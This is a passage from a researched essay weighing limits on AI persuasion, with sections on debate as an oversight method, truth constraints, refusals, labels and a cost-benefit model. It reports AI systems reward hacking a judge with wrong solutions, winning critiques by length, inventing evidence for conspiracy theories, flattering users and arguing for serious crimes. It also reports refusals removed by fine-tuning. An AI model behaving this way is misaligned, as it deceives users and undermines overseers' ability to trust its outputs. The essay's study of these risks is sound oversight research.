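*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that persuasive skill helps. Judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories they could not read. The debaters could read and quote the stories, and software marked genuine quotations. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise.

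| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the AI judges more accurate when they judged debates, but less accurate when they heard from a single adviser. The debaters got better at arguing for either answer, but they improved more when they had the correct one. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations. A limit that weakened honest debaters further would presumably cause more of these errors.

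Later work supports the result for debates. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) reproduced it, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found the same pattern in models trained to debate. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael pointed out a weakness in the earlier comparison: the AI judge had believed the lone adviser about 90 per cent of the time. With a better-calibrated judge, debate was still the only method in which stronger debaters significantly improved accuracy.

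Debate helps less when the judge already has all the information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and questions about images. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. But when the AI judge had the same information as the debaters, it did little or no better after a debate than alone. Stronger debaters helped less than in Khan's experiments, and choosing the most persuasive of several arguments made little difference. Much of the benefit in Khan's experiments may therefore have come from giving the judges facts they lacked, which is also how AI systems seem to change most political opinions.

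### Recent experiments with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Judges were right 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent after it. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy was almost unchanged, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after.

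Each part of the experiment had only about a hundred people, so the gap between debate and the adviser at the end could be chance. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so 57.6 per cent accuracy is a poor basis for supervising anything important. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Among AI judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could be chance.

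*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had a more encouraging result. Debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19 more accurately than consulting a single adviser did, even when they already had strong opinions.

A debater's style can also affect the verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers changed how one side presented its case without changing the facts of the story. Verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. The effect in an average debate may be smaller, because the researchers kept only changes that had already swayed at least one AI judge.

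Speaking order was associated with an even larger difference. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that this could be remedied by holding each debate twice, with the order reversed the second time. Judges who explained their verdict by referring to physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. These judges may have been better at judging anyway, but it would be easy to try asking every judge to check the evidence first.

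### Training models by debate

Debate is mainly meant as a way to train models, but until recently most experiments only tested whether it helped a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a Google model on mathematics problems. The model learned to write and criticise solutions, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in this training.

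Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, even as the judge's approval rose. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable much longer, and accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent. The 2-point gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the later fall is more valuable, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

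The method worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without the limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the solution was wrong. So a cap on length, which is one kind of limit on persuasion, made this form of oversight work better. But a critic may not be able to explain a subtle error in 150 words.

### Persuading the judge or finding the flaw

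The case against suppressing persuasive skill is that people may need something like debate to supervise AI. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system is not sabotaging the research it does for the company. The developer would have to show that the system had become good at debate, that winning debates requires it to be mostly honest, that it would stay honest in use, and that the company could tolerate occasional errors. A model trained to argue badly would fail the first condition, so on this view a limit meant to protect people from AI would remove one of their ways to control it.

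The strength of this argument depends on which skills debaters need. Several results suggest that finding errors matters more than persuading. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors. A single critique produced most of the gain, and further rebuttals added nothing.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a similar conclusion in 2026 with coding problems, visual puzzles and mathematical proofs. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but selecting the critiques that most influenced the judge did not detectably improve accuracy further. With only 28 questions, the group could have missed a small improvement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a cooperative alternative to debate and also found that more persuasive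 arguments brought no meaningful improvement.

But a critic that has found an error still has to explain it in terms the judge can follow. In another experiment by Kenton's team, a model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the weaker judge of the true verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its decisions were too erratic for the model to learn from.

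Khan's results fit this view if much of what he and his colleagues called persuasiveness was skill at choosing the right quotation. A debater therefore needs roughly what the nurse needs to answer the mother's question about measles vaccine, the relevant fact and an explanation the listener can check. It does not need false testimonials or appeals to fear, so a ban on deception would not hinder an honest debater. But a model trained never to take a side could not debate, and one trained to hedge would probably lose to an opponent that sounded certain.

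### Unequal debaters and hidden flaws

If one debater is much stronger, it may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute. Irving and colleagues proposed using the same model on both sides, so a limit on persuasion would also affect both equally. The problem would return if a developer used an older, limited model to criticise a new one that was free to persuade. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates in all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger. The paper also assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other.

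Equal ability doesn't help if neither debater can find the flaw. Suppose Alice presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater has enough computing power to find it. Bob suspects the conclusion is false, but if he has to pick a step to attack, he will probably pick a sound one and lose. Researchers call an argument like Alice's an obfuscated argument. The judge sees that nobody has refuted it, and may accept it because Alice sounds sure of herself.

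*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that Bob estimate how likely each step is to be right instead of choosing one to attack. He could put every step at 99 per cent, which implies that about one of the hundred steps is wrong. Alice can dispute any of his estimates, but she doesn't know where the error is either, so she can't show that a particular estimate is far off. The protocol's mathematical guarantee assumes, among other things, that true claims have supporting arguments that survive small changes in these estimates. This assumption may not hold for a long argument in which every step has to be right.

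A persuasion limit might make the judge less likely to be swayed by Alice's manner. But it would not help Bob find the wrong step in her argument, and it would make it harder for him to explain why a hundred plausible steps do not add up to a sound conclusion.

### Advice from a single system

Most people who use a chatbot get advice from one system, with nobody arguing the other side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judges with a single adviser. Persuasive skill is more dangerous in this position than in debate. In Khan's experiments it made judges with a single adviser less accurate, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) attributes to their tendency to agree more with stronger advisers.

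These experiments may exaggerate the danger, because they made the adviser argue for a wrong answer half the time. Someone who always believed such an adviser would be right 50 per cent of the time, but they would be right 95 per cent of the time if the adviser were. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose its own answer. The AI judge was then as convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. In a debate, the judge was much better at rejecting a wrong choice, though slightly worse at accepting a right one.

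A lone persuader is somewhat more convincing when arguing for the truth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders did better with true claims than with false ones, but the difference was smaller than for human persuaders. The paper suggests that listeners who are unsure may be easier to sway in either direction, and they are probably the people most likely to ask a chatbot. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue better for what they believe, which protects listeners only when those beliefs are correct.

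A developer could therefore restrict how hard its chatbot pushes an individual user and still train strong debaters. It could also offer users a second model that criticises the first one's answer. Liu and colleagues warn that this might not remove the risk, since presentation affected their judges even though the other side could reply.

### Keeping the skill inside the laboratory

Debate is a training method, so a model trained this way can answer questions afterwards without debating anyone. A developer could use persuasive debaters in its laboratory and release a less persuasive model to the public. The released model would keep whatever honesty the training had produced, as long as making it less persuasive did not damage that honesty. Nobody has tested whether it would.

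Keeping persuasive debate models separate from publicly released ones has practical drawbacks. Kenton's team trained one model both to write solutions and to criticise them, so if it were released to the public, it would keep its skill at winning over judges. Training separate models would double the memory required. Keeping the persuasive model in the laboratory would still expose staff to it if it were misaligned.

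The accuracy figures give a rough upper bound on the loss that a limit on persuasion could cause. The table assumes the limit would make debate useless, and so compares debate with the best alternative in each experiment.

| Experiment | With debate | Without debate | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan, human judges | 88% | 78% (one adviser) | 10 points |
| Khan, AI judges | 76% | 54% (one adviser) | 22 points |
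| Carro, human judges | 57.6% | 48.8% (one adviser) | 9 points |
| Kenton 2026, model's best accuracy in mathematics | 74.7% | 72.6% (no critic) | 2 points |

A limit that made debaters somewhat less persuasive would reduce judges' accuracy by less than this. If it removed 30 per cent of debate's advantage (an invented figure), Khan's human judges would lose 3 points and the AI judges between 6 and 7. On tasks where debate does no better than the judge alone, they would lose nothing. The mathematics figure understates the loss because it leaves out the fall in accuracy that followed the peak when there was no critic.

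If the limit applied only to public products, developers would lose almost none of this in their own training, but outside researchers could lose a good deal. Carro's team used a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, for its debaters, and Arcadia Alignment used two others, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. If developers trained persuasive skill out of the public versions, independent teams would need special access to test whether debate works, or would have to rely on what developers reported about their own systems.

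## Comparing narrower limits

A developer or government can restrict how AI persuades without making models worse at argument in general. The main criteria for judging these narrower limits are how much misuse they stop, how much honest use they spare, and how easily people can get round them. Ideally, a limit would hinder the man with the apricot kernels without affecting the nurse.

### Arguing only with accurate claims

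Costello and colleagues tested a truth constraint in 2026, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI system then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o:

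| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, with a truth constraint | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

When free to lie, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard version argued for the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where the researchers told it to. One participant was 49 per cent sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour, and 99 per cent sure after a conversation in which GPT-4o invented evidence for this.

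The truth constraint was just an instruction to use accurate and truthful arguments. It cut the rise in false belief by about 60 per cent and had no detectable effect on debunking. In 15 per cent of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory. It often began to lay out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model argued for the theory, it had only 64 per cent of the standard version's effect. On these figures, switching sides and weaker arguments each account for roughly half of the reduction.

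The remaining 4.6 points came largely from true but selective claims. The salesman could accurately tell a patient that apricot kernels contain amygdalin, which scientists have studied as a cancer treatment, and leave out that it did not work and can cause cyanide poisoning. Someone who checked each claim separately would find nothing wrong. Even in the most accurate quarter of the constrained conversations, belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points. A stricter rule could require the overall impression to be accurate, but the developer would then have to decide which omissions matter, and that is much harder for a tax policy than for a cancer cure.

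A propagandist who writes his own instructions will leave out the truth constraint, so a developer would have to train it into the model. The fourth experiment suggests that this is possible. The researchers told four leading models to argue for the theory and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to argue for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
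| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead of following the instruction. Claude's share of false claims was about half that of Grok and Gemini, but Claude raised belief at least as much. A developer therefore can't judge how misleading a model is by counting its false claims.

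A model like GPT-5.2 could hinder some honest users. Some conspiracies are real, and the model might keep producing arguments for the official account when a journalist is investigating one. Costello and colleagues did not test this. A developer also has to decide how the model should handle claims it cannot check. The woman whose bank charged her twice is the only source for her story, and a model limited to verified facts could not write her complaint. Allowing unverified claims, however, would also let a fraudster supply a false story.

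The researchers also tested corrections. After the first experiment, the participants who had heard arguments for a theory learned that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The belief of the participant who worried about aircraft trails fell from 99 per cent to 10. But the researchers who had arranged the deception corrected it immediately. A fraudster would not, and the victim may have sent the money before anyone else does.

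False beliefs may also spread less readily than true ones. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After arguments for the theory, it rose by at most 9 points, which could be due to chance. Nobody published anything, but the result suggests people are more careful about what they repeat than about what they privately believe.

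### Refusing to argue for extreme acts

A developer can also train a model to refuse requests to promote violence or other serious crimes. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether models do refuse. The test has 600 topics, from harmless matters of taste to mass murder and human trafficking. One model is asked to persuade, a second plays a user who disagrees, and a third judges whether the first tried. The third model's judgements matched those of human raters 84 per cent of the time. The test measures willingness to persuade, and cannot show whether a real person would have changed their mind.

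Every model argued for the harmless claims, and many also argued for crimes that they would not help anyone commit. GPT-4o refused all 100 direct requests for help with serious crimes, but when the researchers asked it to persuade someone else to commit them, it tried in 59 cases. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in about 30 per cent of cases. Developers had apparently trained their models to recognise requests for help with a crime, but not requests to persuade someone else to commit one.

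Some of them have since closed much of this gap. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for serious crimes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, however, agreed to nearly every request, up from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It attempted persuasion in about 90 per cent of cases when set to a low level of reasoning before answering, and 25 per cent when set to a high level. The lighter Gemini 3 Flash, released soon afterwards, did better than Gemini 3 Pro.

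So developers can bring these attempts close to zero, but a good result in one test does not guarantee a good result in the next. An assessor should ask for a test of every release at every setting customers can choose.

This limit barely affects honest users. A youth worker who wants to practise answering an extremist recruiter might lose a useful exercise, but the nurse, the tutor and the charity would be unaffected. It also stops only a small part of misuse, because most fraudsters and political campaigns make requests that look ordinary. The limit is valuable because a chatbot that talks even one person into an attack could cause enormous harm.

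Determined people can get round refusals. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through a service OpenAI offers its customers and removed almost all of its refusals. Attackers can also switch to an open-weight model or repeat the request. If a model agrees 10 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, though the chance is lower if the model consistently refuses the same topics.

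### Capping length and speed

When researchers held AI to human speed and message length, it lost its lead over coached champion debaters, though it kept about 70 per cent of its former effect. A cap on speed and length would therefore weaken AI persuasion, but a propagandist could still get the equivalent of a champion debater for pennies.

The restriction would burden a patient or a student much more. In the same experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that it lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. Suppose a woman who has just received a diagnosis asks a chatbot to compare her treatments, and a full answer takes 294 words, the average length of the AI's unrestricted messages. At 51 words and 92 seconds per message, she would need six messages and about nine minutes. A student who asked for a 1,000-word explanation of a proof would wait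 about half an hour.

Many people would stop after the first message. Fifty-one words might be enough to name the recommended treatment, but not to cover its risks or why some patients choose another. A short answer can leave someone less informed and more likely to follow a recommendation they don't understand.

People who misuse AI could avoid much of the effect of limits on response length and speed. A campaign can ask for a leaflet in six parts and join them together, or hold a thousand slow conversations at once. A romance scammer might even benefit from slower replies, because his victim expects a person who takes a minute or two to type. Participants rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human-like than the fast one.

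Another kind of cap would limit the number of replies. Allowing only one message would cut the persuasive effect by about a third at most, judging by the *Science* experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues. It would also prevent the patient from asking a second question.

A developer could apply caps only to chatbots that campaigns run. That would require campaigns to identify themselves, and honest ones are more likely to do so.

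### Labels and warnings

Telling people that AI wrote a text hardly changes how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some readers were told that an expert AI model had written theirs, others that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, plus or minus about 1.8, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

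Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI. But people's ratings of an argument can differ from its effect on their opinions, which is what Gallegos and colleagues measured.

Labels don't seem to work in conversations either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the kind of notice that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. It moved people by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. People learned little from the label, since at least 98 per cent in every group recognised that they had been talking to AI. A label could even make a chatbot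 more persuasive where people would otherwise think they were talking to a person, because Tomaino found that people argue back less when they believe their partner is an AI.

Disclosing the chatbot's purpose worked much better. A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for a given position, use particular methods of persuasion, and hide that it was trying to persuade. This halved the effect, to 6.3 points. Participants argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought less of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties against it.

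A general warning may do almost as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked about politics with an AI that tried to change their views. Some first read a few sentences explaining that AI can sound confident while being wrong, that people can instruct it to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side. Across the two experiments, the warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60). Also telling people which side the AI would take did not detectably reduce it further. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general.

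The measures tested in these two experiments depend on different people's cooperation. A notice of purpose requires the campaign to describe its instructions truthfully. If an honest charity discloses its aim and a troll farm doesn't, the charity's chatbot moves people by 6.3 points and the troll farm's by 12.6, which is the opposite of what a regulator wants. In practice, the notice might weaken the charity's chatbot less than this, because the chatbot would have no instruction to hide its aim. A general warning doesn't rely on the campaign, because a messaging service or a chatbot's developer could show it to everyone, but CopyCop's websites and a fraudster's own software would not show it.

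Orchinik and Rand tested only contested political questions, and say the result may not apply to factual beliefs. In other experiments, warnings had no significant effect on which e-books people chose, so they may not protect shoppers. They also had no detectable effect on how well AI debunked conspiracy theories, which would be good for the nurse. Perhaps a warning makes people discount one-sided opinions more than facts they can check, but the experiments differ too much to establish this. A study should have the same participants judge accurate and misleading arguments, with and without a warning, to see whether it helps them tell the two apart.

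Nobody knows how long a warning keeps working. Participants read it once, just before a single conversation, but people who see the same warning above every chat may soon stop noticing it.

### Training models to flatter less

Reducing flattery would do little against deliberate misuse. A propagandist wants his chatbot to contradict people who disagree with him, and a model that never flatters can do that well. Reducing flattery would instead help people whom nobody is trying to deceive, such as a user whose delusion the chatbot keeps confirming.

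It could also remove one reason why models might learn to mislead. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated the AI after the conversation. Those who had heard it argue for a theory they half believed rated it as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger than did those who had heard it debunk the theory. Their trust in AI also rose more. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would unintentionally reward it for promoting conspiracy theories.

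Honest users should lose almost nothing when a model flatters them less, and they should often gain. The man who wants to sell candles is better off knowing how many he must sell. Some people want encouragement, and a model that corrects too eagerly could discourage a nervous student, so developers should test for harshness as well as flattery. Reducing flattery doesn't necessarily make a model less persuasive, and GPT-5.4 is an example.

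Users are the most likely to get round this limit. Someone who misses the old praise can ask for it in an instruction or move to a more agreeable chatbot, and some users felt strongly enough to campaign to save GPT-4o. If only one company reduces flattery, it may lose customers to those that don't.

### Banning covert use

A ban on covert persuasion would stop people from hiding that they use AI to persuade, or hiding who is behind it. It could still leave a campaign or charity free to argue as persuasively as it can under its own name.

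Some governments have begun to require this. Campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are texting with a virtual assistant, as Javaid reported in July 2026. Deseret News noted that Utah requires political advertisements to disclose their use of AI, but the United States has no federal policy. In the European Union, a separate regulation requires political advertisements to name their sponsor. Ace Parsi, the West Virginia candidate CBS News interviewed, could comply with a rule like North Dakota's by adding a sentence to his texts.

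The clearest case for a ban is the covert experiment on Reddit. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, users and moderators objected that the AI accounts used false identities and that the researchers profiled people without their consent. After the experiment had finished, Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". A ban would have made the conduct easier to punish, but nobody could have enforced it before the researchers came forward.

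A ban on secret persuasion would do less to reduce AI's total influence, because open persuasion can be much stronger. In the eight-week experiment by Kalla, one open conversation moved people about ten times as far as secret persuasion did. But people in an open conversation know what is happening and can leave, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to hear a political argument. Protecting people's choice of whether to hear such arguments may be a better reason for a ban than preventing changes of opinion.

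Unlike any limit built into a model, a law against covert use applies to conduct, so it covers a campaign that runs a downloaded model as well as one that uses ChatGPT. It works best on organisations that can be traced and have a reputation to protect. Firms that sell AI texting told Javaid that their political clients don't like to publicise it, which suggests that disclosure would deter some of them. A scam compound in Cambodia would ignore the law. A broad ban could also hurt dissidents who need anonymity, so it should let writers withhold their names but forbid them to invent supporters.

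### The options side by side

A purpose-based rule, such as a ban on political campaigning, blocks the honest volunteer as well as the troll, though both can use another company's model. Under restricted access, a hospital would probably pass a developer's checks, so the nurse would still get the model's help. The bank's customer probably wouldn't apply for approval just to write one letter, and an attacker who failed the checks could wait a few months for an equally capable open-weight model.

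Most of the entries below are judgements, because researchers have measured only some of these effects and nobody has tested all the options on the same people.

| Limit | Misuse it stops | Honest use it spares | How easily people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training persuasive skill out | Potentially a lot, across all topics | Little; explanation suffers too | Easily, with an open-weight model |
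| Truth constraint | Much persuasion by false claims, but not selective truth | Nearly all; debunking kept its effect | Easily if it is only an instruction; harder if the developer trains it in |
| Refusal on extreme topics | A small share, but some of the most severe | Nearly all | With some effort, by retraining or switching models |
| Caps on length and speed | About 30 per cent of the effect per conversation | Little for patients and students who need full answers | Easily, by joining messages or running many chats |
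| Label that identifies AI | Almost none, where people already know | Nearly all | Easily, by leaving it off |
| Notice of purpose | About half of the effect on political opinions | Some; honest campaigns lose influence too | Easily, by lying about the purpose |
| General warning | About half of the effect on political opinions | Unclear; probably most factual help | Easily on an attacker's own website or software |
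| Less flattery in training | Little deliberate misuse, but some accidental harm | Nearly all, and many users gain | Easily, by users who prefer a flattering chatbot |
| Ban on covert use | Hidden campaigns by people within the law's reach | Nearly all open advocacy | Hard for known organisations, easy for foreign or anonymous ones |
| Ban on political campaigning | Some political misuse, but no commercial fraud | Little for campaigners, nearly all for others | Easily, with another company's model |
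| Restricted access | Misuse by people who fail the checks | Most for large institutions, little for individuals | Easily, once open-weight models catch up |

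## Adding up the gains and losses

Weighing the harm a limit prevents against the honest help it destroys takes seven quantities:

- *r*, the share of harmful conversations that the limit blocks
- *s*, the share of blocked actors who switch to another model
- *c*, the share of the remaining harm that human persuaders would have done anyway
- *b*, the share of honest conversations that the limit blocks or spoils
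- *N*, the number of honest persuasive conversations for every harmful one
- *D*, the harm that a harmful conversation does
- *B*, the good that an honest conversation does

The limit pays when:

*r*(1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)*D* > *bNB*

(In the earlier estimate of takeover risk, *s* and *b* stood for other things.)

### A broad limit and a narrow one

Suppose a developer trains persuasive skill out of its model, with the illustrative values *r* = 0.8, *s* = 0.5, *c* = 0.5, *b* = 0.3 and *N* = 100. Of every 100 harmful conversations, the limit blocks 80. Half of the people behind them switch to another model, which leaves 40. Human persuaders would have done half of that harm anyway, so the limit prevents the harm of 20 conversations. For the same 100 harmful conversations there are 10,000 honest ones, and the limit blocks or spoils 3,000 of them. Giving up 3,000 honest conversations to prevent 20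 harmful ones makes sense only if *D* is more than 150 times *B*.

A narrow limit might spoil only 2 per cent of honest conversations, or 200 instead of 3,000. *D* would then have to be only 10 times *B* for the limit to be worthwhile.

That comparison slightly overstates the case for the narrow limit, which probably wouldn't stop as much misuse. The truth constraint, for example, cut the rise in false belief by about 60 per cent. If harm falls in proportion to belief, *r* is 0.6 and the multiple rises from 10 to 13, still far below 150.

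Anthropic's latest policy continues its move from broader rules towards narrower ones. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathered its rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section, which covers both commercial and political deception. According to Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026), the update also dropped a blanket ban on using Claude for personalised vote targeting. This should lower *b*, because honest campaigns also tailor their messages. It may not lower *r* much if the people who misuse targeting usually also lie about who they are.

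### Which inputs have evidence behind them

| Input | Value used | Evidence or guess |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 0.8 | A guess for a broad limit; experiments inform it for some narrow ones |
| *s* | 0.5 | A guess; some attackers have switched, but nobody knows what share |
| *c* | 0.5 | Partly informed by what human persuaders cost and how well they do |
| *b* | 0.3 or 0.02 | 0.3 is a guess; the debunking experiments support a low value for a truth constraint |
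| *N* | 100 | A guess |
| *D* and *B* | None | Informed for a few kinds of conversation, guesses for the rest |

The value of *c* varies widely with the kind of misuse. It is near zero for a scam that needs 20 hours of conversation per victim, if paid workers would cost the fraudster more than he could steal. A political campaign that had to hire laypeople on the same budget would keep about a fifth of its influence, so *c* would be about 0.2. Other operations barely need AI to do the persuading. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Much of what it published was apparently original work by local employees who did not know whom they were working for, so *c* is close to 1 for that part of the operation.

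The closest thing to a measurement of *N* comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that customers whose use broke the company's rules accounted for an estimated 5 to 7 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If conversations were proportional to revenue, other customers would have 13 to 19 conversations for every one a rule-breaker had. But the figure covers every kind of violation, and a customer who broke one rule may have used Claude harmlessly most of the time. It also covers all uses of Claude, including coding, whereas *N* is about persuasion. The figure doesn't justify setting *N* at 15, but it does make 100 look less safe.

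*D* can be tiny even when the intent is bad. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate operation around a supposed Israeli think tank, with copied academic papers and an index of "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The operation seems to have reached relatively small audiences. A scam can do far more damage per conversation. If one target in a hundred loses $5,000, the average harm is $50 per target.

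*B* varies as widely. AI raised a customer's chance of relief from a financial firm by about 7 percentage points, so if $1,000 was at stake, its help was worth about $70. A broad limit that prevented this sort of help would be worthwhile only if the average harmful conversation did more than $10,500 of damage. The narrow limit would be worthwhile if the average damage was more than $700. Most honest conversations are presumably worth much less than $70, since few have $1,000 at stake.

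(An economist might object that a refund only moves money from the bank to the customer. But a fraud also only moves money, so an assessor who leaves out the refund has to leave out the stolen savings as well, and count only things like distress and wasted time.)

### Changing one input at a time

Suppose *D* is $50 and *B* is $1, so a harmful conversation does 50 times as much harm as an honest one does good. The narrow limit is then worthwhile, because it requires a ratio of only 10, but the broad limit is not, because it requires a ratio of 150. The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others fixed, to reverse these conclusions.

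| Input | Broad limit would pay if | Narrow limit would fail if |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | No possible value is enough | *r* is below 0.16 |
| *s* | No possible value is enough | *s* is above 0.9 |
| *c* | No possible value is enough | *c* is above 0.9 |
| *b* | *b* is below 0.1 | *b* is above 0.1 |
| *N* | *N* is below about 33 | *N* is above 500 |
| *D*/*B* | *D*/*B* is above 150 | *D*/*B* is below 10 |

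Better enforcement can't make the broad limit worthwhile. Even if the limit blocked every harmful conversation, *D* would still have to be 120 times *B*, or 75 times if nobody switched. To be worthwhile, the limit would have to spare more honest users, which would make it a narrower limit, or there would have to be fewer honest users. At an *N* of 15, its gains would easily exceed its losses.

The narrow limit is more robust, but switching could still wipe out its net benefit. At a switching rate of 90 per cent, which is plausible for well-funded state operations, its gains exactly equal its losses. There is therefore little reason to adopt a limit aimed mainly at such operations, even if it hardly bothers anyone else.

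Three small changes could also together make the broad limit's gains exceed its losses, although none would be enough alone. If *s* and *c* were both 0.3 and *b* were 0.15, the limit would need a multiple of only 38. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) found similar sensitivity in a more elaborate model of a related choice, whether a developer should release an AI model's parameters. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, while varying thirteen inputs. Each policy was best for some combination of inputs, and how often each was best depended strongly on the ranges Commey allowed.

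### What happens as attackers find substitutes

A single value of *s* hides the fact that switching takes time. In Commey's model, the share of actors who have found an adequate substitute after *t* years is:

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

Here λ is the rate at which they find one. Commey's baseline is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. These are assumptions about powerful AI models in general, and nobody has measured the rates for persuasion.

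If *s* is set to the attackers' rate, 38 per cent of attackers would have switched after six months, 61 per cent after a year and 85 per cent after two. The multiple the broad limit needs would rise from 75 at the start to 194 after a year and 501 after two. For the narrow limit, it would rise from 5 to 13 and then 33. A limit that is worth having when a new model comes out might therefore no longer be worth keeping two years later.

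But honest users find substitutes too. If they did so at the defenders' rate, the broad limit's multiple would rise only to 124 after two years, because three-quarters of the honest users it affects would have switched by then. Some honest users and some misusers might never switch, which is why Commey models casual misusers separately.

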